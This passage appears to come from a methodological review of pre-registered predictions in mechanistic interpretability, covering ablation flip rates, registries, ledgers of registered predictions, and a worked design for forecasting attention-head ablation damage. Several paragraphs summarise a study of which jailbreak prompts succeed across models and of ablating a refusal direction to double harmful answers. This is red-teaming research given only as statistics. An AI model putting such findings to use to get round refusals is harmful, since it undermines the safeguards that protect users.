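Much of the disagreement also comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections and is part of the statement. Among circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for randomly drawn circuits, so the software finds something real. But the 27.5% average includes the circuits of 5,000 or more connections, which all led to the same statement. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs flipped.

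Agreeing on only one choice would not lower the flip rate much. The performance measure is the most influential choice, but if all analysts used the same one, the flip rate would still be 59.4%. If they agreed only on the type of ablation, it would be 70.1%.

These results come from one model and one task, and they concern which components an analyst includes in a circuit, not the damage from ablating one of them. Vaccaro found similar instability when testing whether language models' estimates drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 specifications, the results ranged from strong drift towards the number to strong drift away from it.

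Registering a single specification would not have resolved the disagreement. One analyst could register a method that points to early layers, another could register one that points to late layers, and both could honestly report that their predictions were confirmed. Registration shows that neither searched for a favourable method, but not that either method is right. Vaccaro therefore suggests registering a set of specifications and a rule for combining them.

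### Would rerunning the experiment be enough?

Vaccaro cites economists who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Many ablations are that cheap and quick. Vaccaro replies that low cost also makes it easy to try many specifications and report one, and that published code reproduces only the final analysis.

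Nosek and colleagues partly agree with the critics. They recommend that researchers who can collect data very easily treat every first experiment as exploratory. If the experiment produces an interesting result, its design and analysis script become the registration for a second run.

With a language model, the second run needs new prompts, because the old ones would normally give the same numbers. New prompts can expose a result that depended on an unusual sample, but not one that depended on an ablation or score the researcher chose because it favoured the prediction, since the second run repeats that choice. The circuit results suggest that such choices matter more than the sample of prompts. Mahale found a flip rate of 73.1% among pairs of specifications that used the same random sample, almost the same as for all pairs.

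### What readers can and can't verify

Without a registration, readers can't see attempts that went unreported. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points to two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and calls for a standard way to audit such experiments. A registration gives an auditor something to compare with the published paper. It also prevents researchers from quietly weakening a claim that has failed, which is why *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for fixing numerical pass marks before the analysis.

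Someone still has to compare the published paper with its pre-registration. Nosek and colleagues cite a review of published papers from pre-registered studies, in which 40% of the papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome.

A prediction file's date is also weaker evidence when outsiders can't verify it. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the researchers recorded each prediction file's timestamp and its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits the file. They acknowledge that these records are local and not in a third-party registry. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) also says that outsiders can't audit its internal timestamps. Unless an outsider holds a copy, a hash can show only that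 a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, not when they recorded it.

A public registry shows when a prediction was registered, but not what the researcher already knew. In a drug trial, the results don't exist until patients have taken the drug. But GPT-2 small has been public since 2019, so a researcher could ablate a head first and then register a prediction about it. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to state that they have not begun collecting data and to disclose which prompts and models they tried beforehand. Vaccaro accepts that researchers can still lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier.

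Data that the researcher could not have seen gives stronger protection. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) proposes registering a prediction before generating the test data, then testing it on models that were not used to develop it. A model released after the registration would be even better.

### Falsifiable claims and their assumptions

A registry also accepts predictions that could hardly fail, such as "ablating a name mover will change the logit difference". *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) objects that "A pre-registration that cannot fail is not a pre-registration." That paper plans an experiment on whether instructing a model to reason hurts its performance, and its prediction would fail if the effect went in the wrong direction or was real but smaller than three percentage points. Registering a prediction doesn't make it demanding, but it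 preserves the exact wording so that readers can judge how demanding it was.

Calls for interpretability research to make demanding predictions predate most of these registrations. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers relied too much on intuition and striking visualisations. One of their examples was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. Other researchers had replaced all of a model's learned parameters with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps therefore could not have been explaining what the model had learned, even though they looked convincing.

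Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | No result could refute it. |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. | It is testable, but their existence would not show that the network needs them. |
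| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. | It predicts the result of an intervention. |
| Strong | Accuracy on images with the feature should fall in proportion to the ablated neuron's selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, ablating those should do more harm. | It predicts a pattern of damage and names a rival explanation. |

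The strong version resembles a forecast that ablation damage will be proportional to direct effect. That forecast is easy to refute, which is a virtue, but compensation can make it fail even when the researcher is right about what the component does. Leavitt and Morcos mention redundancy between neurons as one reason single ablations can mislead. Their recommendations concern the content of a hypothesis, not when the researcher wrote it down, so a paper could follow them all and still present a hypothesis formed after seeing the results.

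In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat the demand and add that claims about a model's internals should be reproducible and predict failures before they occur. They find that many current claims do not meet this standard because an intervention affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as intervening on a different feature.

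A registered prediction may leave open when to stop testing. A researcher who checks the average after every 100 prompts and stops once it looks favourable will overstate the result. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives the average to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, after 738 tests, but only if the researcher fixed that number beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. In the simplest version, the margin after 738 tests would be about 0.11 instead of 0.05. A more efficient version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments.

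Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to disclose the assumptions that connect an experiment to a causal claim. They want papers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They examined ten interpretability papers, including the IOI study by Wang and colleagues, and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions. They report the same for a larger sample of 30 papers, but the coders for that sample read only abstracts and bibliographic details, so they could have missed a section in the main text.

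Lin and Liu summarise their complaint as "Validation is not identification". An ablation that lowers the answer's logit shows that the component affects the output, but not that it does so in the way the researcher proposes. A failed forecast is also ambiguous, because either the researcher's account of the component or another assumption behind the forecast may be wrong. Listing "no compensation" as an assumption in the registration makes it clear in advance that a failure could come from that assumption.

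## Registered interpretability predictions and how they turned out

A registered prediction that uses direct effect to forecast ablation damage would test the "no compensation" assumption, but no researcher seems to have published one. Researchers have registered other predictions about model internals, a few of which concern ablation.

### Predicting ablation effects from gradients

The closest case is *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. The researcher trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters on strings made from three kinds of bracket. At each position, the model has to identify the current token, count the open brackets, and flag whether the string is still valid. The aim was a complete specification of how the model does this, and the researcher set four thresholds for it before the analysis:

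- Behaviour: the KL divergence between the specification's output probabilities and the model's must be below 0.0001.
- Weights: after alignment, the mean squared difference between their weights must be below 0.001.
- Patching: the predicted and measured effects of patching single components must have a correlation above 0.99.
- Ablation: the predicted and measured losses from ablating single components must also have a correlation above 0.99.

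The ablation threshold applies to a correlation, so it tests whether the forecasts match the pattern of damage across components, not its size. If every forecast were exactly double the measured damage, the correlation would still be 1.

The original plan was to use attribution patching to predict the patching effects from gradients. The researcher tried this on five versions of the model trained with different random seeds. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. None came near 0.99, and in three versions the components with larger predicted effects tended to have smaller measured ones.

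The researcher's explanation is that these effects are changes in the model's loss, or prediction error, which training has brought close to a minimum. Suppose the loss is x², a component's normal activation is x = 0, and its average activation is x = 1. The gradient at 0 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no damage, but replacing the activation with its average raises the loss by 1. In a real model the gradient is not exactly zero, but it is mostly noise.

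Attribution patching did no better on Pythia-70M, with a correlation of 0.05, although that test covered only six components and eight short passages. Neither result rules out using gradients to predict a drop in a logit, because a logit doesn't flatten out as the loss does when a model is almost certain of the right answer.

### A forecast that became a measurement

The researcher then switched to integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over many points between the component's average output and its normal one. In the example, the gradient of x² is 2x, which averages 1 between 0 and 1, so the method predicts the damage of 1 exactly. With 32 points, the correlations between predicted and measured effects rose above 0.999.

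That success was guaranteed, because adding up the gradient along the whole path always gives the total change in the loss, so the forecast equals the measured damage apart from small numerical errors. The researcher acknowledges that these passes only confirm that the code works. The specification also met the weight threshold automatically, because it was the trained model itself with its parts labelled. Only the behavioural threshold could fail, and the specification missed it with a divergence of 0.000174. The researcher reported this as a near miss and traced most of it to the bracket count.

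A harder test used the ablation effects in one version of the model to predict those in the other four. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, so even the best forecast explained less than half the variance.

The researcher attributes this failure to rotation: separately trained models represent the same information, but their residual stream coordinates are rotated relative to each other. The evidence for these rotations is good, but rotation alone can't explain the failed ablation forecasts. If one model were just a rotated copy of another, removing the same component would do the same damage in both. The models must also distribute the computation differently across components, or the alignment must have matched some components incorrectly.

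### A ledger of 42 predictions

Li and Sreedhar (2026) provide a much fuller record in *Natural Ungrokking*, which studies how a small language model can learn a rule and lose it again during the same training run. For example, the next word after "Sue cried because" should be "she" rather than "he". One model with 11.5 million parameters, trained on web text, got 94% of such test items right by step 925 and almost none by step 3,500, although its training text still contained examples of the rule. Li and Sreedhar proposed that a rule survives if the text supports it often enough to outweigh a competing tendency, in this case a general tendency to predict "he".

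They recorded every measure, threshold and predicted direction before reading the data that would decide it:

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a small training set (pilot) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Survival of rules in two kinds of training text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same pattern in public models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| How much support a rule needs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
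| Internal signs of the loss | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Restoring a lost rule | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Restoring it early or late in training | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying a rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Destroying a second rule | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Transfer to new test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The researchers treated a prediction as unscoreable if the experiment failed a validity check, which they had also fixed beforehand. In one experiment, they changed 64.5% of the relevant pronouns in the training text. Performance on the pronoun rule collapsed as predicted, but performance on unrelated rules also fell in two of three runs, so the result did not count. They scored a prediction about the public Pythia models as a failure even though it missed its threshold by only 0.008.

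Seven of the groups also had a falsifier, a result that would count against the group's main claim. Two of these falsifiers occurred. One occurred because a single model trained on web text ended with 77% accuracy on the pronoun rule, when the researchers had assumed that every such model would end below 50%. The other came from the attempt to restore the rule.

Li and Sreedhar also measured attention heads' direct contributions and the damage from ablating them, but this work was exploratory, and they had not registered a forecast of the damage. In each model that kept the pronoun rule, one of the eight heads, always in the last layer, supplied at least 75% of the heads' total direct contribution to the choice between "she" and "he". Zeroing that head removed most or all of the model's preference for "she". In the strongest case, it reduced the logit difference of 20.5 by 20.3. Direct effect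 would have identified the right head here, as one might expect in a last layer.

### Safe and risky predictions

A tally of 22 passes and 12 failures gives every prediction equal weight, but some had little chance of failing. Li and Sreedhar predicted that the pronoun rule would disappear if they changed every "she" that supported it to "he". It disappeared in all three runs, and any other result would have been very surprising. Their prediction that larger changes would always do more harm was somewhat more likely to fail. It also passed, though four levels would fall in the predicted order by chance 1 time in 24.

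Failed predictions differ just as much. For a second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", the prediction was that the strongest change would also make a control test fail. The control held in every run, so the prediction was wrong, but the working control made the other results easier to interpret.

The riskiest predictions concerned restoring the pronoun rule. The researchers predicted that the rule would recover if they added supporting sentences to the web text at the density that sustains it in a collection of children's stories, and also at three times that density. The rule didn't recover in any run, so the amount of evidence that sustains a rule may not be enough to restore it.

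Another risky prediction failed at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ways of grouping small pieces of a network's weights into mechanisms. The registered prediction was that the Fisher method, which groups pieces that affect the output in similar ways, would do best. Its main rival, coactivation, groups pieces that matter on the same inputs. On 20 small networks whose correct groupings were known, coactivation averaged 0.992 and Fisher −0.012, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The gap was too large for any reasonable change of threshold to alter the result.

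In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that get models to answer harmful requests. They had predicted that a model's training data would affect which of these prompts work at least as much as the random seed of its pretraining does. Instead, the seed mattered more than five times as much as the training data, and this became the paper's main result.

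They also registered a prediction that ablating a direction linked to refusal in the models' activations would double the rate of answers in every model. It did so in 10 of 12. Predicting an effect in every model is riskier than predicting an average effect, because a few exceptions can decide whether the prediction holds.

Repeated failures can also leave a hypothesis with little content. In another project from 2026, a researcher trained small transformers on seven kinds of data and proposed that the residual stream holds a feature only if the model needs it to predict the next token. A model that traces a path through a maze needs the current cell and the goal, but not the starting cell. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe (a small classifier that reads a feature from the activations) would identify the starting cell only slightly better in the trained model than in an untrained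 one. The threshold for the gap was 0.10, but the measured gap was 0.15, so the prediction failed.

The researcher then revised the hypothesis to allow for attention heads that copy early tokens forward whether or not the model needs them. Two new predictions concerned web-server logs:

- The size of a session's first request should be present, because heads can copy it. This passed, with a gap of 0.17.
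- A running count of large responses should be absent, because the model would have to compute it for no purpose. This failed, with a gap of 0.29. The gap was still 0.22 after the researcher controlled for position in the log.

Only the claim about copying held up, and the researcher concedes that it may just restate what a residual stream does. The researcher came up with the claim to explain the maze result, so that result doesn't count as a success, which leaves only one.

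### Measures that blurred the verdict

Li and Sreedhar registered a theory of how much support a rule needs, and both of its predictions failed. But the program that counted supporting examples recognised only single-token names, and it found no girls' names in web text. We therefore can't tell whether the theory or the count was wrong.

A simpler count fits the results better. By this count, the two rules that the models lost have about one supporting example for every two opposing ones, and every other rule has at least as many supporting examples as opposing ones. Because the researchers chose this count after seeing the results, they registered a new test of it on models they had trained but not yet examined.

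A poor measure can also make a prediction pass too easily. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of jailbreak templates (standard wordings for wrapping around any harmful request) whose average success rates differed by 2 to 5 percentage points. They predicted that the better template in a pair would change at least twice as often between models from different pretraining runs as between models from the same run. It changed 58.5% of the time between runs and 18.6% within a run, so the prediction passed easily.

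However, the averages included the two models being compared. If one template leads by 10 points in the first model and trails by 4 in the second, its average lead is 3 points. A reversal therefore makes a pair more likely to fall in the 2-to-5-point range. When the researchers grouped the templates by the gap in one model instead, the rates were 43.4% and 29.3%, a ratio of only about 1.5. The prediction passed as registered but would have failed with this measure.

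To prevent another kind of easy pass, Mayner declared beforehand that beating a rival method would count only if the rival worked, meaning that it gave a higher similarity score to pieces from the same mechanism than to pieces from different ones at least 60% of the time. On a second benchmark, with 27 artificial cases, Fisher scored 0.36 and the rival, coactivation, scored about zero. Mayner did not count this as a win for Fisher because coactivation had ranked the pairs correctly only 47% of the time.

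Huang's larger rerun showed that the apparent specialisation of heads in the copying task was a fragile result. Huang had committed in advance to a single rerun, which ruled out repeating the test until the result looked better.

### Rules that changed after registration

Li and Sreedhar's failed attempt to restore the pronoun rule was open to an obvious objection, because they had spread the supporting sentences evenly over the training run and about 36% of them arrived after the model had lost the rule. They wrote a dated amendment that put all the sentences into the first 2,400 steps and stated what they would conclude from each possible result. They wrote it after seeing the first results but before starting any of the new runs. The rule again failed to recover in all three runs. In one of them, accuracy reached 100% while the extra sentences lasted and fell once they stopped. The amendment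 doesn't change the original verdict, because the first failure stays on record and the new prediction could have failed too.

Mayner also kept a changed question separate from the original one. The plan for a language model with 67 million parameters required test text from documents not used in earlier steps, but the dataset doesn't record which document a passage comes from. Mayner therefore reported no verdict on the planned question. Before calculating any test results, Mayner wrote a new protocol to test whether two other gradient-based methods could beat coactivation. Neither did, and in one test, ablating the groups found by coactivation lowered the log-probability of the expected token by 7 to 8 more than ablating the groups found by either alternative.

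Other changes make a verdict harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues list 11 changes they made after registration, with the effect of each on the reported numbers, and 11 analyses they chose after seeing the data. One change concerned their attempt to reproduce an existing training run. They had registered that its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, must stay within 1% of the original's. The difference reached 4.7%, but they accepted the run anyway, partly because its starting weights and data order were identical to the original's. That may have been reasonable, but it meant they no longer used the registered threshold to decide whether to accept the run.

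*Polymorphism Is Rotation* describes a change to the training method as its only deviation from the original plan. But the project also replaced the prediction method, dropped the independently written specification, and cut the behavioural test from 100 million samples to 10 million. The new prediction method matters most, because the original forecast had failed and its replacement was guaranteed to succeed. The paper explains this openly, but the final correlations of 0.9996 and 0.9997 are misleading on their own.

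### Checking the dates and counting the successes

The records also differ in how well an outsider can check that the predictions came first:

| Project | Fixed beforehand | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| *Polymorphism Is Rotation* | Four numerical thresholds | An earlier position piece, with no registry entry or dated commit for the thresholds |
| Li and Sreedhar | Measures, thresholds, directions, validity checks and falsifiers | A released document with a version tag, dated amendments and a code history |
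| Seven small transformers | Probe thresholds for two of the seven kinds of data | Commits in a public repository, dated 27 and 31 May 2026 |
| Chang and colleagues | Predictions, main measures and rules for interpreting results | Their own register, with no link to an outside registry |
| Mayner | Main method, rival methods and the minimum standard for a rival | No public timestamp |

Commit dates normally come from the researcher's own computer, so they are stronger evidence of when a prediction was recorded if the repository was already public at the time.

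In Li and Sreedhar's ledger, 22 of the 34 scored predictions (65%) passed. That figure can't be used to estimate how often interpretability predictions succeed, because several of the predictions concern the same runs, and one surprising result can make more than one of them fail. The tables from Chang and colleagues can't provide a success rate either, because they leave out some of the checks that passed.

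The sample of projects is also unusual. The researchers chose to register predictions and publish the outcomes, so they may be more careful than most, or more willing to report failures. Nearly all the models are small, with between 104,000 and about a billion parameters. Estimating a success rate for the field would require a list of every registered project, including those abandoned or never published.

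## Designing and scoring a registered prediction about ablation damage

Suppose a researcher wants to forecast the damage from ablating each of six attention heads in a 12-layer language model. The numbers in this example are invented unless they come from a named study. On IOI prompts, the heads' direct effects on the logit difference are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The researcher believes these heads copy the right name to the last position, but has so far run only the intact model.

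Two later heads, one in each of the last two layers, also attend to the right name but directly add little to its logit. The researcher suspects they are backups, because attention to "Mary" was a good way to identify the documented backups in GPT-2 small.

### Rival forecasts

A successful forecast means more if a plausible rival would have failed. The researcher therefore registers three forecasts, plus a baseline that ignores direct effect:

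| Forecast | Damage from ablating one head alone | Damage from ablating it once the suspected backups are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 100% of its direct effect | 100% of its direct effect |
| Fixed fraction | 40% | 40% |
| Backup | 20% | 80% |
| Baseline | 0.3 for every head | 0.3 for every head |

For the last column, the researcher ablates both suspected backups and records the logit difference, then also ablates one of the six heads and measures the further drop. This further drop excludes the damage from ablating the backups themselves.

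The equality forecast assumes that later layers don't respond to the ablation. The fixed-fraction forecast would be right if later layers restored 60% of every loss through so many components that two missing heads made no difference. The backup forecast attributes most of the compensation to the two suspected heads and leaves 20% for normalisation and everything else. The percentages and the baseline come from an earlier study of a different model.

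Not every head is useful for telling the forecasts apart. The forecasts for the damage from ablating the first head alone are 2.0, 0.8 and 0.4. For the sixth head, they are 0.20, 0.08 and 0.04, and measurement error could easily hide such small differences.

### What to fix before the ablations

For *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, the researchers wrote a short contract for each model. It fixed the data split, the layers, the method, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each. The held-out data then had one chance to meet each mark, and the researchers reported the misses too. A contract for the six heads might read:

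| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version of the weights |
| Prompts | 200 pilot prompts and 1,000 new test prompts from a fixed generator |
| Position | Ablation and scoring at the last token |
| Score | Logit difference |
| Replacement | The head's average output over the pilot prompts |
| Heads | The six with the largest direct effects on the pilot prompts |
| Controls | Every other pair of heads from the suspected backups' two layers |
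| Main pass mark | Mean absolute error of at most 0.2 in both conditions, with the whole 95% interval below 0.2 |
| Secondary pass mark | Correlation of at least 0.8 between direct effect and damage |
| Unscoreable | Any failed validity check |

A registered prediction should specify what will replace the ablated component's output. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports the Gemma-2-2B experiment in which replacing with zeros and replacing with averages gave opposite results. Its author had used zeros and half-drafted a write-up of a clean one-head circuit before trying averages. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeros because they change the size of the residual stream most.

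The researcher uses the pilot prompts to choose the heads, then measures their direct effects again on the test prompts, still without ablating anything. If a head made the top six partly by luck, its direct effect will probably be smaller on new prompts. A forecast based on the pilot figure would then be too high.

The control pairs show whether losing any two late heads would make the six more important. Each of the two layers has 11 heads besides the suspected backup, which gives 121 pairs. The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. Huang calculates the p-value as (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of control draws and k is the number of those draws that did at least as well as the chosen heads. With 121 pairs, the p-value can't go below 1/122, or about 0.008.

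Control heads drawn from the same layer are less useful near the input. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), ablating five selected heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B lowered accuracy at continuing sequences by 80.5 percentage points, but ablating five random heads from that layer also lowered it by an average of 57.5 points.

The researcher calculates the 95% interval by repeatedly resampling the 1,000 test prompts, so the interval applies to these six heads on prompts of this kind. Asiaee recommends stating which population of inputs and interventions a result is about. A claim about attention heads in general would require a random sample of heads, and six would be too few. Even if their correlation were 0.8, the usual 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.98.

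The rules for declaring a result unscoreable need as much care as the pass marks, or researchers can use them to discard failures. Li and Sreedhar checked whether the measure worked and whether the intervention damaged unrelated abilities. As a check of the first kind, for instance, they did not score predictions about a model's internal preference for a rule if that preference had never reached a set minimum.

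For the six heads, the first kind of check might require the intact model to prefer the right name on at least 95% of the test prompts. This check can fail. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, so the prompts or the scoring must differ. The second kind might require that ablating the suspected backups raises prediction error on ordinary text by less than 5%.

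Some changes to the registered plan will be unavoidable. Mahale kept a dated, append-only file of deviations and noted whether he made each decision before or after seeing the affected result. He also tested the arbitrary cut-offs that defined his circuit-size categories, and the flip rate stayed between 72% and 75% when he halved or doubled them.

### The run that has to match

Before the real test, the researcher ablates each head while holding every later component and the final normalisation at their values from the normal run. Apart from rounding, the logit difference must then fall by the direct effect lost, which is 2.0 for the first head.

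If the drop is 1.7 instead, there is a mistake in the code. It may ablate the wrong position, fail to freeze the normalisation, or remove part of another head's output, as in the faulty code Huang found. If the drop is 2.0, the ablation and the direct effect calculation agree, but the researcher has learned nothing about how the network responds. All three forecasts are compatible with this result, so it counts as a validity check, not a successful prediction.

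Letting only the normalisation adjust adds little, because the researcher can calculate the new scale from the residual stream and the head's output in the normal run, without ablating anything. The result is a better starting point for a forecast than the frozen-scale direct effect, but it still doesn't include any response from later heads or MLP layers. Evidence about those responses has to come from runs in which at least some later components can change.

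### Scoring an invented result

Suppose all the validity checks pass and the ablations give these results:

| Head | Direct effect | Damage alone | Damage with backups gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For head 1, the equality forecast of 2.0 misses the damage of 0.5 by 1.5. Averaging such errors over the six heads gives:

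| Forecast | Mean error, alone | Mean error, backups gone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.80 | 0.25 | Failed |
| Fixed fraction | 0.24 | 0.45 | Failed |
| Backup | 0.15 | 0.12 | Passed |
| Baseline | 0.13 | 0.55 | Failed |

The backup forecast passes, provided that its 95% intervals also stay below 0.2. Its support comes from the second condition, where average damage rose from 0.30 to 0.85. This increase is specific to the suspected backups if removing the control pairs raises damage only to 0.32 on average and no pair raises it as far as 0.85. Ablating the heads one at a time would not have been enough to support the forecast, because the baseline did slightly better in that condition.

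The correlation between direct effect and damage misses the secondary pass mark for single ablations, at 0.14, but meets it with the backups removed, at 0.95. Meeting it isn't evidence for the backup forecast over the other two, because all three predict damage proportional to direct effect and so have the same correlation with the result. With only six heads, one head can change the correlation a lot. Without head 6, the single-ablation correlation would be 0.75.

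Ablating head 6 does more damage than its direct effect in both conditions, probably because later heads use its output. None of the forecasts allowed for this. The backup forecast passed because the rule averages over heads, but it would have failed a rule requiring every head to come within 0.2. The researcher should report the miss on head 6 alongside the pass.

### What a failed forecast refutes

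The equality forecast failed badly, but that doesn't show that the six heads don't copy names, because the forecast also relied on an assumption about the rest of the network. Philosophers call this general difficulty the Duhem-Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can never test a single hypothesis, only a group of them together (Gillies 1995, *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*). W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all claims to knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

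The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the members of such a group in a formula. In slides from 2003, Meehl joins the theory of interest to auxiliary theories, a clause that other things are equal, assumptions about the instruments, and the conditions of the experiment. Only all of these together imply the predicted observation. For the equality forecast, they are:

- the theory: the six heads copy the right name
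- auxiliary theory: the logit difference is a sum of component contributions divided by a common scale
- other things equal: later components and the scale don't respond
- instruments: the code removes the intended output
- conditions: the prompts and position are as registered

If the prediction is false, at least one of these assumptions must be false. The frozen run makes a coding error unlikely, and the arithmetic of the residual stream is not in doubt. The remaining candidates are the assumptions that the heads play their proposed role and that other components don't compensate when the heads are ablated.

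A failed prediction need not count equally against the component's proposed role and the assumption that nothing compensates for its removal. Suppose the researcher was 90% sure of the role and 30% sure that nothing would compensate, and treated the two as independent. Suppose also that low damage is impossible if both are true and equally likely in every other case. After seeing low damage, the researcher should be 86% sure of the role and 4% sure that nothing compensated.

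However, this calculation depends on the starting probabilities, which did not come from the experiment. Holists, who defend Duhem and Quine's position, agree that scientists treat a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions differently after a failure, but they attribute this to considerations such as simplicity, not to evidence (Sober 2004). Sober argues that refuting them requires showing how evidence can affect the hypothesis and the assumptions differently.

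The second condition provides some evidence of this kind. Ablating head 1 once the backups are gone causes damage of 1.7. That fits a head that supplies the name and has backups, and it would be surprising if the head had no part in the task. The result therefore counts against the assumption of no compensation and slightly supports the claim about the head.

A forecaster could instead assume "no compensation" for the duration of the test and attribute any failed prediction to an error in the claimed role. Rubin (2025) criticises this general approach, in which researchers temporarily assume that other things are equal so that a causal theory can be refuted. The objection is especially strong here because researchers have measured compensation many times, so a forecaster has good reason to think the assumption is false before the test begins.

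### When compensation explains every result

Replacing "no compensation" with "there may be compensation" creates the opposite problem, because some amount of compensation fits any result. Suppose head 1 has a direct effect of 2.0. If the damage is 0.5, the researcher can say that the network restored 1.5. If the damage is 1.9, they can say that compensation was weak. They can explain an improvement of 0.3 after removing the head as overcompensation, and damage of 3.0 as the ablation disrupting later components.

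According to a 2025 summary of Meehl's 1990 paper *Appraising and Amending Theories*, a theory is worth saving after a failed prediction if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions. The changes should affect only its less central parts, follow from its central ones and lead to something new. Explaining a failed prediction with "the network compensated" doesn't meet this standard until the researcher says what else should be true if it did.

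The backup forecast meets it by committing to three further claims:

- Size: ablating a head alone does about 20% of the damage its direct effect would suggest. Damage of 1.5 from head 1 would have contradicted this.
- Location: the two suspected heads supply most of the compensation. If the researcher ablates head 1 and holds these two at their normal outputs, the damage should rise from 0.5 to about 1.6. If it stays at 0.5, the compensation comes from somewhere else.
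- Joint ablation: head 1 should do about 1.6 of damage once the suspected backups are gone.

The second and third claims are not interchangeable, because an OR gate would satisfy the third even if neither backup changed its output. The location test needs its own controls. When Gong and colleagues held eight random heads fixed after ablating the name movers, the logit difference fell by an average of 0.27, with a spread of 0.37. A single random set could therefore have come close to the 0.57 drop for the documented backups.

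If the location forecast fails, suppressing components may have supplied the compensation instead. This new hypothesis is reasonable, and if it is correct, these components should have negative contributions in the normal run that shrink after the ablation. But the original forecast still failed, and testing the new hypothesis requires new data. Li and Sreedhar prepared for this kind of follow-up by training models from three more random seeds and leaving them unexamined for a later replication.

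There is some evidence that researchers can forecast compensation this precisely. When Ahmad and colleagues tested their fitted lines on new doses, the median error was 9% of the range of a unit's contribution. But predicting average responses between doses already measured is easier than predicting the effect of completely ablating a head for the first time.

A failed prediction with a fixed pass mark can also be useful. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* attributes three of its most useful results to thresholds that made failures clear. One was the discovery that attribution patching could run opposite to the measured effects.

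### A correct forecast does not establish the role

Inferring a head's role from a correct forecast is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Ablating head 3 caused the predicted damage, but instead of copying the name it attends to, the head might raise the logit of the first name in the sentence, or of whichever name the model already favours. On a narrow set of prompts, any of these three roles could produce the same direct effect and the same damage.

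Nor does a head's apparent role reliably predict damage. Xu looked for the attention patterns that define the familiar head types in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. He replaced the matching heads' outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy on IOI prompts, in percentage points:

| Heads selected by attention pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
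| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Someone forecasting from the GPT-2 small circuit would have expected ablating the name movers and S-inhibition heads to hurt performance in every model. In Pythia, ablating the heads that attend like name movers raised accuracy by 7 points. Ablating random sets of heads from the same layers raised it by an average of 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the improvement may be partly noise.

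Xu concludes that these Pythia heads accompany the computation without causing it. But ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with the 26 points expected from adding the two separate effects, and reduced the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. The name-mover-like heads may therefore matter once the S-inhibition heads are gone, which separate ablations could not show.

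Ablating the selected heads can also improve accuracy. In another of Xu's tasks, the model reads where two people live, then names one person's city. Ablating the five heads with the most relevant attention pattern in Pythia raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and ablating any one of them alone also raised it. Most of these heads attend mainly to the first token. The results show that a researcher can't predict even the sign of the damage from a plausible attention pattern. They don't show how well direct effect would have predicted it, because Xu selected the heads by attention.

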